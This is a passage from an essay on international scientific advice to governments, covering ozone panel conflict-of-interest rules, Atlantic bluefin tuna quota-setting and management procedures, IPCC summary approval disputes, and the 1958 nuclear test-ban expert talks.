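The rules on conflicts of interest took longer. In 2011 the parties asked the panel to revise its draft guidelines on recusal, in which members withdraw from work that affects their own interests, and to look at how other international bodies handled recusal. The parties adopted the guidelines in 2012 with the new terms of reference, and said it was essential to avoid "even the appearance of any conflict" between members' interests and their duties.

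Each member must now file a declaration every year and report any material change within 30 days. UNEP's *Terms of reference of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel* requires members to disclose their patents, shares, jobs, consultancies, research grants and significant advice to governments, as well as who pays for their work on the panel. They must also disclose the patents, shares and jobs of their partner and dependants. Members may withhold commercially confidential information, but they must say so and stay out of all discussions and decisions on related topics.

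None of these interests automatically disqualifies an expert. The guidelines define a conflict as a current interest that a reasonable person would think significantly impairs the member's objectivity or gives someone an unfair advantage. Strong opinions do not count, nor do past interests that can no longer affect the work. If talks with the member do not settle the matter, the panel can exclude one of its own members from a topic by a three-quarters vote. The co-chairs of a committee can exclude its ordinary members, who may appeal to the panel.

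The panel's experts handle one another's conflicts of interest, whereas the Stockholm Convention leaves such conflicts to its conference of the parties. Leaving them to the panel makes it harder for a government to remove an expert whose findings it dislikes. But it also means that most of the panel must be troubled by a member's interest before anyone can force that member to step aside.

A 2026 task force shows how the rules apply when the subject is money. Industrialised countries contribute to the treaty's Multilateral Fund so that developing countries can afford to comply. Every three years the parties ask the panel to estimate how much the fund needs, and they requested the next estimate in 2025. According to UNEP's *TEAP Replenishment Task Force (Decision XXXVII/6) Members*, one co-chair, Bella Maranion, works for the US Environmental Protection Agency. The United States is one of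 the countries expected to contribute to the fund. The other co-chair, Suely Carvalho of Brazil, directed the UN Development Programme's Montreal Protocol unit until 2013. Another member, Bassam Elassaad, is a consultant who prepares project documents for the UN agencies that help developing countries carry out the phase-outs.

All three have disclosed these ties. Members must declare consultancy work like Elassaad's, and the guidelines ask for a balance of perspectives and affiliations. A task force without anyone who had planned such projects would probably estimate their cost less well. The parties can check the declarations before reading the estimate, and they then negotiate the sum themselves.

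### Was ozone an easy problem?

Sceptics object that the panel succeeded because ozone was an easy problem. Fairly few companies made the main ozone-depleting chemicals, and affordable substitutes existed or soon appeared. On this view, almost any competent committee would have done well. The comparison of six regimes by Andresen and colleagues supports their argument.

Methyl bromide was a harder problem for the same panel. The farmers, nurseries and mills that used it had different pests, soils and local laws. In California, strawberry growers already used alternatives on more than 30% of their land, but their representative said steep slopes, some soil types and local regulations ruled out alternatives elsewhere. The growers and their governments also had a strong reason to emphasise the obstacles, because a successful nomination let growers use methyl bromide for another year.

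The objection is largely right about the quality of the advice. The committee could not explain why alternatives would fail for most of the tonnage requested, and it depended on the applicants for much of its information. Parson's explanation would also predict this when companies can hope for an exemption. But the panel had some influence. The parties adopted its lower figure for American uses in March 2004 and kept the exemptions to one year, which forced every government to justify its request again. The United States received 8,075 tonnes for 2006, according to *Bromuro de metilo*, an account by the campaign group RAPAL Uruguay. That was well below the 2005 total but far from a phase-out.

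The exemptions also made it harder to adjust the treaty. At the March 2004 meeting, the European Community proposed further cuts in developing countries' use of methyl bromide before their 2015 deadline. Panel studies had shown that those countries were making good progress. Several developing countries refused to discuss new cuts until they knew how much methyl bromide the richer countries would keep using. They argued that they could not persuade their farmers to give it up faster while competitors abroad were using more. The parties agreed only to consider further reductions "preferably by 2006", and Uganda reserved its position even on that.

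## Fisheries: catch advice that ministers overruled, and the rule that replaced the yearly bargain

Governments that share a fishery regularly need an estimate of how many tonnes their boats can catch without depleting the stock. Researchers can measure how closely governments follow this advice by comparing it with the quotas they then set, and have found large gaps. For Atlantic bluefin tuna, governments eventually stopped bargaining over the total catch and adopted a formula that calculates it from new data.

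### How the Atlantic tuna commission sets a quota

The International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT) is a body of governments that manages tuna and similar fish under a 1966 treaty. Its Standing Committee on Research and Statistics has given it scientific advice since 1970. All five of the world's tuna commissions have a scientific committee. These committees typically include government scientists, academics, invited specialists, and experts from the fishing industry and environmental groups (Galland, Nickson and colleagues, *On the importance of clarity in scientific advice for fisheries management*, 2018).

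Because nobody can count the tuna in an ocean, the committee's working groups use computer models to estimate how large a stock is and how it would respond to different catches. The models use statistics on catches, fishing effort and fish size. The usual benchmark is the maximum sustainable yield, the largest catch that a stock can support year after year. The full committee turns the results into advice. At the commission's annual meeting, governments set a total quota for each stock and divide it among themselves.

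Governments need to make some decisions before scientists advise on quotas. The scientists may be able to estimate that a certain quota gives a depleted stock a 60% chance of recovering in 15 years, but they can't use a model to determine whether 60% is high enough or 15 years soon enough. If governments don't decide, the scientists have to guess what they want or offer a range.

### Eastern bluefin from 2007 to 2010

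Atlantic bluefin tuna form two stocks, an eastern one that spawns mainly in the Mediterranean and a western one that spawns mainly in the Gulf of Mexico. In the Pew Charitable Trusts' essay *Tuna Managers Must Favor Precaution Over Politics to Protect Atlantic Bluefin's Recovery*, Amanda Nickson writes that decades of overfishing had severely depleted both by 2009, and that scientists had clearly advised that the quotas were far too high. Pew is an American organisation that campaigns for tighter limits on fishing, and Nickson directed its work on tuna.

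Boats were also catching more than the quotas allowed. The eastern quota for 2007 was 29,500 tonnes, but Japan alone reported importing 32,356 tonnes of processed bluefin that year, according to a paper in the Danish parliament's records. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because bluefin gain weight in fattening farms and lose it again in processing. But the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Mind the Gap* (2011) cites an analysis that found significant gaps between the quotas and the amount of eastern bluefin traded each year from 1998 to 2008. It also quotes ICCAT's own scientists, who wrote that catch limits "were not respected". Hidden catches harmed the fish and also made the scientists' advice less reliable, because they used catch statistics in their next assessment.

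A 2008 independent review of the commission was heavily critical, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Independent Review Calls for Improved Management of Atlantic Tunas and Sharks* (2016). Governments also faced the threat of a trade ban, which the parties to CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered wildlife, were to consider at their conference in March 2010. A ban would have cut exporters off from Japan, where much of the catch ended up.

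In November 2009 ICCAT's members cut the eastern quota from 22,000 tonnes to 13,500 for 2010 and agreed to shrink the fishing fleet drastically, according to European Sources Online. The CITES parties then rejected the trade ban. Nickson attributes the cut to scientific evidence and public outcry that had become too serious for governments to ignore. Scientists had been giving the same warning for years, so the timing probably depended less on the advice itself than on the growing consequences of ignoring it.

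The governments also gave the scientists a goal for the quotas. According to ICCAT, future quotas had to be low enough to give the stock at least a 60% chance of reaching the size that supports the maximum sustainable yield by 2023. The commission asked its committee for a table of recovery scenarios with chances of success from 50% to 90%. Governments still negotiated the quota, but they could now see how much risk a larger one added.

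Within five years the eastern stock showed clear signs of growth. The quota cut coincided with the fleet cut, so their effects are hard to separate. A second independent review, in 2016, found that ICCAT's management had improved, particularly for eastern bluefin.

| Year | Eastern bluefin quota (tonnes) | How governments arrived at it |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 29,500 | Negotiation, far above the scientific advice |
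| 2009 | 22,000 | Negotiation, above the advice |
| 2010 | 13,500 | Negotiation, in line with the advice |
| 2017 | more than 23,256 | Negotiation, above the advised maximum |
| 2025 | about 40,600 | Formula |
| 2026–2028 | 48,403 | Formula |

### Loose wording and the advice of 2017

As the stock grew, governments wanted to raise the quota. In 2014 the committee advised them to keep it at 13,500 tonnes or raise it "moderately and gradually" to no more than 23,256. The committee mentioned steps "over e.g. 2 or 3 years". Governments took this to mean they could reach the maximum in two or three years, and raised the quota by 72% in three. The co-chair of the assessment later told Galland and colleagues that he had meant each step to last two or three years, so that scientists could see its effect before the next one. In 2016 the governments also exceeded the maximum.

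Something similar happened in 2015 with bigeye, another valuable tuna. The scientists had run their projections to 2028 only because that was 15 years after their last data. Negotiators cited 2028 as the recovery date the scientists had recommended, and adopted a plan with a 49% chance of meeting it. Galland and colleagues think bigeye could have recovered sooner because it breeds so early and prolifically. Their evidence on what the scientists intended comes from private conversations, but the scientists' wording was loose enough for governments to read 2028 as a recommendation.

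In 2017 the committee's own judgement came into question. Nickson, a critic writing just after the committee met, reports that the western stock was at most 45% of its size in 1974, when it was already depleted, and would probably decline further. For it to grow, the quota would have to fall from 2,000 tonnes to 1,000. The committee gave no verdict on whether the stock was overfished, yet it recommended raising the quota to 2,500 tonnes. It also gave no verdict on the eastern stock, and recommended a quota of 36,000 tonnes by 2020 although it expected that catch to shrink the stock.

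The committee may have had a scientific reason for giving no verdict on the western stock. Galland and colleagues note that scientists made very different assumptions about how large the stock could become. Without an agreed healthy size, they could not easily say how far below it the stock was. A predicted decline also does not prove that a quota is too high, because a stock above its target size will shrink when boats catch the maximum sustainable yield. But without a verdict, governments could not tell whether a decline was harmless or dangerous.

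Nickson suggests that politics influenced the advice, but she offers no direct evidence and says ICCAT's rules forbid her to discuss what any country or individual said at its meetings. Those rules make it hard for outsiders to find out whether government scientists on the committee defended their governments' interests. Later quotas suggest the eastern advice was less reckless than she feared. She warned that 36,000 tonnes would be the highest eastern quota ever, and the quota for 2026 is a third higher.

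### How often governments follow the advice

Galland and colleagues compared every piece of management advice that ICCAT's committee had given since 1970 with what governments did. They counted a decision as following the advice only if it matched exactly. Governments followed the advice 39% of the time, took no action 40% of the time, and adopted measures that departed from it 21% of the time. At the tuna commission for the western and central Pacific, governments followed the advice only 17% of the time from 2005 until the study. Three of the four authors worked for Pew, which paid for the research.

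ICCAT's members followed scientific advice more closely during the bluefin crisis. According to the Pew Charitable Trusts, 88% of their decisions from 2009 to 2014 stayed within the advice, compared with 43% in 2015 and 2016. The second period is short, but the drop fits the view that governments paid more attention to the advice while they were under pressure.

Galland and colleagues argue that governments would make better decisions if scientists wrote more clearly. They support this with examples, but did not grade the advice for clarity and compare the results. The most persuasive example is western bluefin tuna. In 1998 scientists recommended a quota of between 1,500 and 2,500 tonnes, and governments chose 2,500. Ten years later the range was wider, from zero to 2,400 tonnes, but the scientists "strongly" advised against an increase. Governments kept the existing quota and lowered it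 for the following year.

The eastern stock is a counterexample. Before 2009, scientists told governments clearly that the quotas were too high, and governments set them too high anyway. Clear wording makes it harder for a government to claim falsely that it followed the advice, but this is useful only if somebody will hold the government to account.

The European figures are more detailed. Each year the European Union's fisheries ministers meet behind closed doors for three days to set the following year's quotas. Their biological advice comes from the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), an intergovernmental scientific organisation. *Landing the blame* (Carpenter, Kleinjans and colleagues, 2016) covers about 3,000 of these quotas, for 47 species from 2001 to 2015. About half could be compared with scientific advice.

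For each quota, the researchers subtracted the advised catch from the agreed one. If ICES advised 4,900 tonnes and ministers agreed on 10,000, the excess was 5,100. A quota at or below the advice counted as zero, so caution over one stock could not cancel out excess in another. The researchers then added up the excess and divided it by the total advised catch. This method gives large stocks more weight and can include stocks for which ICES advised no fishing, where a separate percentage would be infinite.

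On average, ministers exceeded the advice by 20%, or about 471,000 tonnes a year. The excess fell from 33% in 2001 to 7% in 2015, but the share of quotas set above the advice stayed at about seven in ten. For Atlantic waters, the New Economics Foundation (2017), the campaigning think tank where Carpenter worked, put the excess at 13% in 2016 and 6% in 2017. In 2017 ministers still set 76 Atlantic quotas above the advice, by a total of more than 217,000 tonnes.

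These figures are estimates, because the areas that ICES advises on often differ from the areas that ministers set quotas for. The researchers asked the European Commission how it matches them, but it did not explain. Where one ICES area covered several quota areas, the researchers divided the advised catch equally among them. This could distort the result for a particular stock, but it is unlikely to explain the fall since 2001, because the method stayed the same throughout.

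Quotas exceeded the advice most for the countries facing the deepest cuts. The advice would have cut Spain's quotas by 23% and Portugal's by 24% in an average year, more than any other country's, and both received quotas 37% above the advised level. Across the 15 countries in the study, the size of the advised change accounted for 56% of the variation in how far quotas exceeded the advice. Each country's share of a quota is fixed, so ministers who want more fish for their own fleet usually have to argue for a larger total. John Gummer, a former British fisheries minister, said the arguments were "not about conservation, unless of course you are arguing about another country".

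An earlier study that Carpenter and colleagues cite found that between 1984 and 1992 European ministers followed catch advice closely only when it called for small changes. A high compliance rate can therefore mean that the scientists recommended little change.

### A formula agreed in advance

Under a management procedure, governments agree on a formula before they know what quotas it will produce. Negotiators could also use this kind of rule to set thresholds for AI systems. By 2018 only one tuna commission, which manages southern bluefin, had tested and introduced a complete procedure, according to Miller, Anganuzzi and colleagues (2018). ICCAT adopted one for Atlantic bluefin in 2022.

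Governments first state their objectives, such as how likely the stock should be to reach a healthy size, how much risk of collapse they will accept, and how much the quota may change at one time. Scientists then build many computer simulations of the ocean, varying whatever they are unsure about, such as how many young fish survive or how much the eastern and western stocks mix.

In each simulated year, the program produces an imperfect survey of the fish, much like real surveys at sea. It uses the formula under test to calculate a quota from that survey, then removes the catch and lets the remaining fish breed. The scientists know the true size of the simulated stock, but the formula uses only the survey. After several simulated decades, they can check whether the formula protected the stock despite the survey errors. They repeat this many times for each formula.

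A small example with invented numbers shows how governments might choose. Suppose they want at least a 70% chance that a stock will be healthy in 30 years and at most a 10% chance that it will collapse. A survey gives the stock a score, with 100 as the target. Scientists test three formulas:

| Formula (all numbers invented) | Chance of a healthy stock | Chance of collapse | Average quota (tonnes) |
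|---|---|---|---|
| A: 100 tonnes for each survey point | 78% | 6% | 10,200 |
| B: 130 tonnes for each survey point | 61% | 15% | 11,600 |
| C: as A, but the quota may rise by at most 20% or fall by at most 30% at a time | 74% | 8% | 10,000 |

Formula B allows the largest catch but fails both tests. A is the safest, but fishing companies dislike sudden changes, so the governments choose C. The current quota is 10,000 tonnes. The next survey gives a score of 130, which would raise the quota to 13,000 tonnes under A but only to 12,000 under C. Three years later the score falls to 60. A would give a quota of 6,000 tonnes, but C allows a cut of only 30%, from 12,000 to 8,400. Boats can catch 2,400 tonnes more than under A when the stock is weak. The governments accepted that risk when they chose C, and the 8% chance of collapse already includes it.

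Under this procedure, governments still set the objectives but find it harder to overrule an inconvenient result. When they choose the formula, they don't know which years will be bad, so none of them can tailor it to next season's catch. A minister who later wants a higher quota must persuade the others to break a rule they all accepted. Scientists no longer have to write a recommendation under pressure each time a quota expires.

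A formula cannot stop boats from hiding their catches, and it can fail if the ocean behaves in a way that no simulation included. Scientists therefore need to keep checking the stock and tell governments if conditions move outside the range they tested. Governments also have to adopt the quota that the formula produces.

### Seville, November 2025

At their November 2025 meeting in Seville, ICCAT's members set bluefin quotas for 2026 to 2028 at 48,403 tonnes for the eastern stock, an increase of 19.3%, and 3,081.6 tonnes for the western stock, an increase of 13%. The management procedure sets the total catch but not each country's share. ICCAT (2025) reports that the totals followed the procedure, but that governments agreed on the totals and on new national allocations only after "long and intense discussions".

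The procedure raised both quotas in Seville, so the meeting did little to test whether governments would obey it. The European figures show that governments resist most when the advice requires deep cuts, so the real test for bluefin will come when the formula produces a much lower quota.

Governments also agreed in Seville to use a management procedure for western skipjack, a smaller tuna, with a constant quota of 30,844 tonnes for the same three years. None of the 15 measures they adopted at the meeting set a new quota for bigeye, although ICCAT's scientists had also fully assessed that stock in 2025 and the second independent review had named its management as a concern nine years earlier.

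## The climate panel: what governments gain and lose by approving the summary line by line

The tuna commission's scientists write their advice, and governments then decide how much of it to follow. In the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), governments also negotiate the wording of the advice. The panel has 195 member governments and does no research of its own. About every six years, thousands of volunteer scientists produce a new set of reports on the published research, according to INGSA (2023), an international network for government science advice. The three main reports cover the physical science of climate change, its effects and how to adapt to them, and ways to cut emissions. Each has more than 1,000 pages and a "summary for policymakers" of about 30 pages, which far more people read.

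### Who controls which part of a report

The IPCC's rules of procedure (2013) give governments the most control at the beginning and end of a report. Experts meet to draft an outline. The governments then decide whether they want the report, and agree on its scope, outline, schedule and budget. Elected officers of the panel choose the authors, mainly from lists that governments and observer organisations supply. Outside experts review the first draft, and governments and experts both review the second.

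Governments already argue at the outline stage, because the outline determines what the authors will assess. They met in Hangzhou in February 2025 to settle the outlines for the panel's seventh assessment. Portfolio's *Óriási károkat okozhat Trump lépése a globális klímaügynek* (2025) reports that Diána Ürge-Vorsatz, a vice-chair of the panel, complained afterwards that key terms in the working documents, including "Paris Agreement" and "fossil fuels", had been removed or challenged.

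Under the panel's rules, governments "accept" the finished chapters, which means they agree that the text is comprehensive, objective and balanced without going through its wording. The lead authors remain responsible for the content, and the cover must state that governments have not approved the chapters in detail. Governments "approve" the summary, which means they discuss and agree on every line. If the approved summary no longer matches a chapter, the authors may change the chapter to fit, but they must list the changes in writing.

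Hannah Hughes, a political scientist who attended approval sessions and interviewed participants, describes the sessions in *The Politics of Approval* (2024). A session usually lasts about five days. Staff project the section under discussion at the front of the hall, and its authors sit on the podium beside the chairs. Delegates propose changes, and the authors say whether the chapters support them. When delegates can't agree, the chairs send them to a smaller group with some of the authors.

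The written rules require only that the lead authors "should be consulted" about whether the summary matches the chapters. In practice, Hughes reports, the lead authors judge whether a proposed revision is acceptable. This stops governments from inserting claims that the chapters contradict, but it does much less to prevent deletions, since a summary has to leave out most of the report.

IPBES has a similar approval procedure, but governments gave the UN's scientific panel on AI none.

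### Four deleted figures

The best-known deletion took place in Berlin in April 2014, when governments approved the summary of the report on cutting emissions. The draft sorted countries into four groups by income: high, upper middle, lower middle and low. This was sensitive because the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, set emission limits for developed countries but not for developing ones. Whether to keep that division was one of the most contentious questions in the negotiations, then under way, that led to the Paris Agreement. Grouping countries by income separates large, fast-growing economies such as China from the poorest countries, which makes it easier to argue that those economies should limit their emissions too.

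The dispute had begun years earlier. Hughes reports that when governments approved the outline, many developed countries wanted the authors to assess how to categorise countries, and large developing emitters resisted. The dispute continued in the written comments on the final draft. One reviewer objected to a statement that developed countries bore much of the responsibility for climate change, arguing that developing countries had produced 48% of emissions since 1850. China complained that the draft emphasised 2000 to 2010 and ignored emissions per person over the long term. These comments were more about which numbers the summary should show than about whether the numbers were correct.

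In Berlin, a smaller group worked on the passage over three days and failed to agree. The governments then deleted four figures and all the related paragraphs. People close to the talks told the Center for American Progress, a think tank, that Saudi Arabia had objected to the income groups, with support from India, Egypt, Venezuela, the Maldives and others. The material stayed in the full report, but anyone who read only the summary would miss it.

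People who worked on the report disagreed about how serious this was. Robert Stavins, an economist who helped write it, complained that governments had rejected any text that conflicted with their negotiating positions, according to the climate news site Carbon Brief. Ottmar Edenhofer, who co-chaired the group behind the report, said the group had tried to conduct "a rational debate of facts and values" and had come under attack for it. But he did not think new procedures were the main answer, according to *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments*, a statement from PIK, his research institute in Potsdam.

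Three other authors, Navroz Dubash, Marc Fleurbaey and Sivan Kartha, defended government approval in the journal *Science*. National Geographic reported that they thought shielding the scientists from governments would make the summary less useful, and that they called for more and earlier discussion between the two sides. They have a point about the income groups, because no way of sorting countries is neutral when treaty obligations may depend on it. But the governments could have shown the same emissions under several groupings instead of deleting the figures, which left readers of the summary with less information about who was emitting what.

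### Does approval make the findings too cautious?

Some governments try to weaken the text. In 2007 the draft stated the panel's central finding, that greenhouse gases from human activity had "very likely" caused most of the recent warming. Hughes reports that China and Saudi Arabia proposed removing "very" or adding a qualification. The authors kept "very likely" in the published summary.

By 2022, Saudi Arabia was focusing on how the summary described cuts in fossil fuel use. At the session on that year's emissions report, it asked at least seven times to add the word "unabated", which would limit a sentence to fuels burned without capturing their carbon dioxide. The United States and China also helped weaken the summary of the panel's overall report in 2023, according to EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text*.

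Other governments push the opposite way. Saint Lucia, Saint Kitts and Nevis, and Trinidad and Tobago together made about 6% of the recorded interventions at the 2021 and 2022 sessions. They often spoke in support of the authors, or about urgency and the goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C. So a record of who asked for what can't show whether the final text was too cautious.

A better test is to compare the panel's findings with what happened later. The panel has warned that warming will pass 1.5°C in the early 2030s, but newer studies suggest this could happen before 2030, according to Dawn's *Nations fail to break deadlock on UN climate report timing*. The panel may therefore have been slightly too cautious. But the newer studies could draw on several more years of measurements, so the gap may only show that the panel's reports were out of date. Even if the panel was too cautious, the authors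 could have been responsible rather than governments, since the authors also have to agree among themselves before governments see the draft.

The evidence that approval makes summaries longer is much firmer. According to Hughes, *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) found that summaries grew by an average of 17 to 53% during approval in the fourth and fifth assessments. The 2022 summary on cutting emissions grew from 31 pages to 53 during its session. Hughes suspects that some governments may have wanted it harder to use. Some of the growth may be harmless, because governments also ask for explanations and for further findings from the chapters.

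### What approval is supposed to achieve

As with delegate committees, supporters argue that taking part commits governments to the result. SEI's *Political implications of data presentation*, a summary of the article by Dubash and his co-authors, calls this "an important measure of governmental ownership". The panel's findings have informed every major UN climate agreement for three decades and contributed to the 1.5°C goal in the Paris Agreement, according to the Reuters report *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026). But governments might have used the findings because they trusted the scientists, so this record doesn't show how much approval added to the panel's influence.

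Some material that governments did not approve line by line has still influenced negotiators. A chapter of the 2007 emissions report included a table, later known as the Bali Box, showing how developed and developing countries might share emission cuts. Governments had accepted the chapter but had not approved its wording. Negotiators took up the table at that year's climate conference in Bali, and it shaped their discussions, although they eventually rejected the approach.

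Approving a summary does little to bind a later government, as the United States has shown. American delegates helped approve the 2023 summary, but under President Trump the United States stayed away from the Hangzhou meeting in February 2025 and left the panel in January 2026, depriving it of its biggest funder. Other governments can still quote the text that the American delegates agreed to.

Approval also gives developing countries more say over a text written mostly by scientists from rich countries. The United States, Germany and Britain supplied 34% of the authors who drafted the summaries for the fifth and sixth assessments. At the approval sessions for the sixth, India made 15% of the recorded interventions with a fairly small delegation.

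Many of the poorest countries benefit less from line-by-line approval. Of the 177 countries that attended at least one of the sessions Hughes counted, 104 sent a single delegate. One person can't be in two negotiating groups at once or keep working through several nights. Governments often get the final draft only a day or even an hour before the session opens, which favours those with a team of specialists. Hughes estimates that about 30 governments do most of the work of approval.

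### The dispute over the seventh assessment

An approval session takes only a week or two of an assessment that lasts years. The seventh assessment began in July 2023, and its final report is due in late 2029. Most of that time is spent on writing and review, but governments also have to agree on the schedule, which has caused much more delay than approving the text.

Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the group on physical science, told Reuters that governments normally approve a timetable in minutes. This time they failed to approve one at six meetings in a row. They disagree over whether all three reports should be ready for the global stocktake, a review of progress under the Paris Agreement due to end at the UN climate conference in November 2028. European countries, small island states and the least developed countries want them ready by then. Saudi Arabia, India, Russia and several others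 want the reports on adaptation and on cutting emissions to come out in 2029.

Delegates narrowed the choice to four options at the sixth meeting, in Addis Ababa in October 2026. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists them.

| Option | Physical science | Effects and adaptation | Cutting emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
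| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

The countries that want more time argue that a rushed schedule would exclude scientists from poorer countries, who work on the reports unpaid and have fewer resources to publish their own research. "If you have a process that goes very quickly … it wouldn't be inclusive," Joyce Kimutai, who represents Kenya, told Reuters. Bomzan adds that the technical part of the stocktake ends in June 2028. Even under the two fastest options, only the report on physical science would be out by then, though ministers could still use the other reports in November.

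Their opponents suspect that oil producers want to avoid pressure to cut emissions. Lisa Schipper, an editor of the coming reports, said some countries were using the debate as a "stalling tactic". Russia's economy ministry replied that tying the reports to UN negotiations would threaten the panel's independence.

Addressing the reasonable concern about scientists from poorer countries does not necessarily require a later date. The least developed countries are among those asking for the earlier one. In Addis Ababa, Zambia suggested that the panel could meet the 2028 deadline and still protect developing countries' participation by avoiding overlapping reviews and giving them more support, according to Asianet Newsable's *Deadlock Over Climate Science Schedule Raises Fresh Questions* (2026).

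Requiring consensus helps whichever side benefits from delay. The countries that want later reports don't have to persuade anyone, because each meeting without a decision makes the 2028 dates harder to meet. The chair, Jim Skea, suspended the Addis Ababa session after some delegates from developing countries and small islands had left to catch their flights home. The governments had also failed to agree on a budget, which left the panel with a "serious funding crisis", according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026).

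Nearly 120 of the assessment's 664 authors responded with an open letter promising to keep working, according to UA.News' *IPCC scientists will continue work on reports despite deadlock*. They argued that an assessment can't serve its purpose if it appears after the decisions it should inform.

The governments met again online in early December and agreed on a budget for 2027. But they put off funding for some of the meetings authors need to prepare the reports, according to UA.News' *Климатическая группа ООН отложила финансирование ключевых встреч* (2026). The panel announced that its work could continue. Vautard called the announcement "misleading" because the work would continue only "under very difficult conditions", as Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reported. Skea had warned in April that the reports could be ready by the end of 2028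 only if governments settled the timetable before the end of 2026. The governments have postponed that decision to a March 2027 meeting in Singapore.

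## The nuclear test ban: experts from rival states, from 1958 to 1996

When the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a ban on nuclear tests in the late 1950s, they sent scientists to negotiate, whereas in the climate panel governments negotiate over the wording of a text that scientists have written. Neither government trusted the other to stop testing, so a ban depended on whether secret tests could be detected. A conference of experts concluded in 1958, after seven weeks of talks, that they could, but within five months the United States was disputing that conclusion. A second group of experts began work in 1976 and spent twenty years designing and testing a monitoring system, much of which went into the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996.

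### Geneva, summer 1958

President Eisenhower wanted scientists to agree on a monitoring system before political talks began. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, at first refused because he thought experts could not solve a political problem, but he agreed in May 1958. Eisenhower had written to him that technical studies were "the necessary preliminaries to putting political decisions actually into effect". According to *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996), Soviet officials took this to mean that a treaty would follow the talks, while the Americans thought the talks would establish whether a treaty was feasible.

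The historian Kai-Henrik Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* describes how the scientists in the American delegation disagreed about a ban. Ernest Lawrence opposed it, Robert Bacher moderately favoured it, and James Fisk, who led them, counted as neutral. The State Department sent only three fairly junior observers, whereas the Soviet delegation, led by the geophysicist Yevgeny Fedorov, included a senior diplomat, Semyon Tsarapkin. Britain, France and Canada joined the Americans in a single Western team, and Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania sent delegations of their own.

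Most kinds of test were fairly easy to detect. An explosion in the air gives off radioactive debris, pressure waves and a radio pulse, and the sound of an explosion at sea travels thousands of kilometres. But a bomb buried deep enough leaves no debris at the surface, and from a distance it can be detected only by the waves it sends through the ground. Earthquakes send out similar waves, so the experts had to work out how to tell explosions from earthquakes.

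The only method the experts accepted for telling explosions from earthquakes was to look at which way the ground first moved. An explosion pushes rock outward in every direction, so the ground at every distant station should first move up. In an earthquake, blocks of rock slip past each other, and the ground first moves up at some stations and down at others. When the signal is weak, the background trembling of the ground hides this first movement. The Western scientists therefore wanted at least five stations to record a clear signal from each event.

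The number of monitoring posts depended on how small an explosion the system had to identify. Scientists measure the force of an explosion, or its yield, in kilotons, each equal to 1,000 tons of TNT. The Hiroshima bomb was about 15 kilotons. The experts first aimed for one kiloton, which by Western calculations would take about 650 posts worldwide. The Soviets proposed 100 posts. The Western delegation then suggested aiming for five kilotons, which would take 160 to 170 posts by Western criteria and 130 by Soviet criteria. Shortly before the conference ended, the Soviets accepted the Western figure.

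The agreed report called for 160 to 170 posts on land and about ten ships. The experts expected this network to identify at least 90% of ground shocks as strong as a five-kiloton explosion. That would leave 20 to 100 unidentified events a year, and inspectors would have to visit the sites. The experts did not settle who would order a visit. The Western side wanted an inspection after every unidentified event, while the Soviets wanted a commission to decide case by case, with a veto for each member country.

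Herbert Scoville, a CIA official, writes in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban* that some of the agreement came from evidence and some from political concessions. Soviet scientists presented optimistic theoretical ranges for detecting explosions by sound. In response, three Western scientists spent a night analysing more than 200 observations of real tests and found that the ranges were much shorter. The Soviets then accepted the Western draft with minor changes. For weeks they opposed using aircraft to collect debris, apparently because they feared spying. They gave way only after a delay in which they seemed to be waiting for orders from Moscow.

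Scoville adds that the talks changed Western views of Soviet intentions. Many American delegates had suspected that the Soviets wanted a system they could cheat, but the Soviets pressed for one that could detect very small explosions, which would have made cheating harder.

The conference also succeeded because both sides kept mainly to technical questions. The Soviets spent the first two days demanding a promise that testing would stop if the experts agreed, then dropped the demand. Later that year, another conference of experts met in Geneva to discuss how to prevent surprise attacks. The Western delegations came to study methods of observation and inspection. The Soviet side also wanted to discuss policy, including troop withdrawals and a ban on nuclear weapons in Germany. The second conference ended in December without an agreed report.

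### New data after an agreed finding

The experts had based their estimate for underground explosions on a single nuclear test, a 1.7-kiloton American explosion called Rainier. In October 1958 the United States set off several more underground explosions as part of a test series called Hardtack II. On 5 January 1959 an American negotiator told Tsarapkin that the new data implied the Geneva network would identify 90% of events only from about 20 kilotons upwards, not from five. Fisk considered the new data much more reliable than the Rainier data, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*.

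The dispute was largely about how many earthquakes look like a small explosion. Seismologists describe the strength of a ground shock by its magnitude, and earthquakes become roughly ten times as common with each one-unit drop in magnitude. If an explosion of a given yield has a lower magnitude than scientists thought, more earthquakes resemble it, and inspectors have more suspicious events to check.

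American scientists fitted the new data with the formula M = 3.65 + log Y, where M is the magnitude and Y the yield in kilotons. The Soviets preferred M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y. The formulas nearly agree at 20 kilotons, giving magnitudes of about 5.0 and 5.1, but at one kiloton they give 3.65 and 4.2. The 1958 report had estimated that 10,000 earthquakes a year were stronger than a one-kiloton explosion. The Americans raised this estimate to 25,000, and the Soviets lowered it first to 7,400 and then to 3,000.

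The two sides differed partly because they used different measurements. The Earth's inner layers bend seismic waves so that few reach the surface between about 1,000 and 2,000 kilometres from an explosion. Stations in this "shadow zone" record weak signals, which lower the average magnitude. The Americans included these stations and the Soviets left them out. The Soviets also excluded the smaller explosions when they fitted their formula.

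Another American finding, that a test in a large underground cavity would be harder to detect, was even less welcome in Moscow. A bomb packed tightly in rock crushes the rock around it and sends out strong waves. In a large enough cavity, the walls only flex and spring back, so the waves are weaker. Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, helped develop a theory that a cavity could weaken the signal by a factor of up to 300. By that estimate, a country could hide an explosion twenty times as strong as the Hiroshima bomb.

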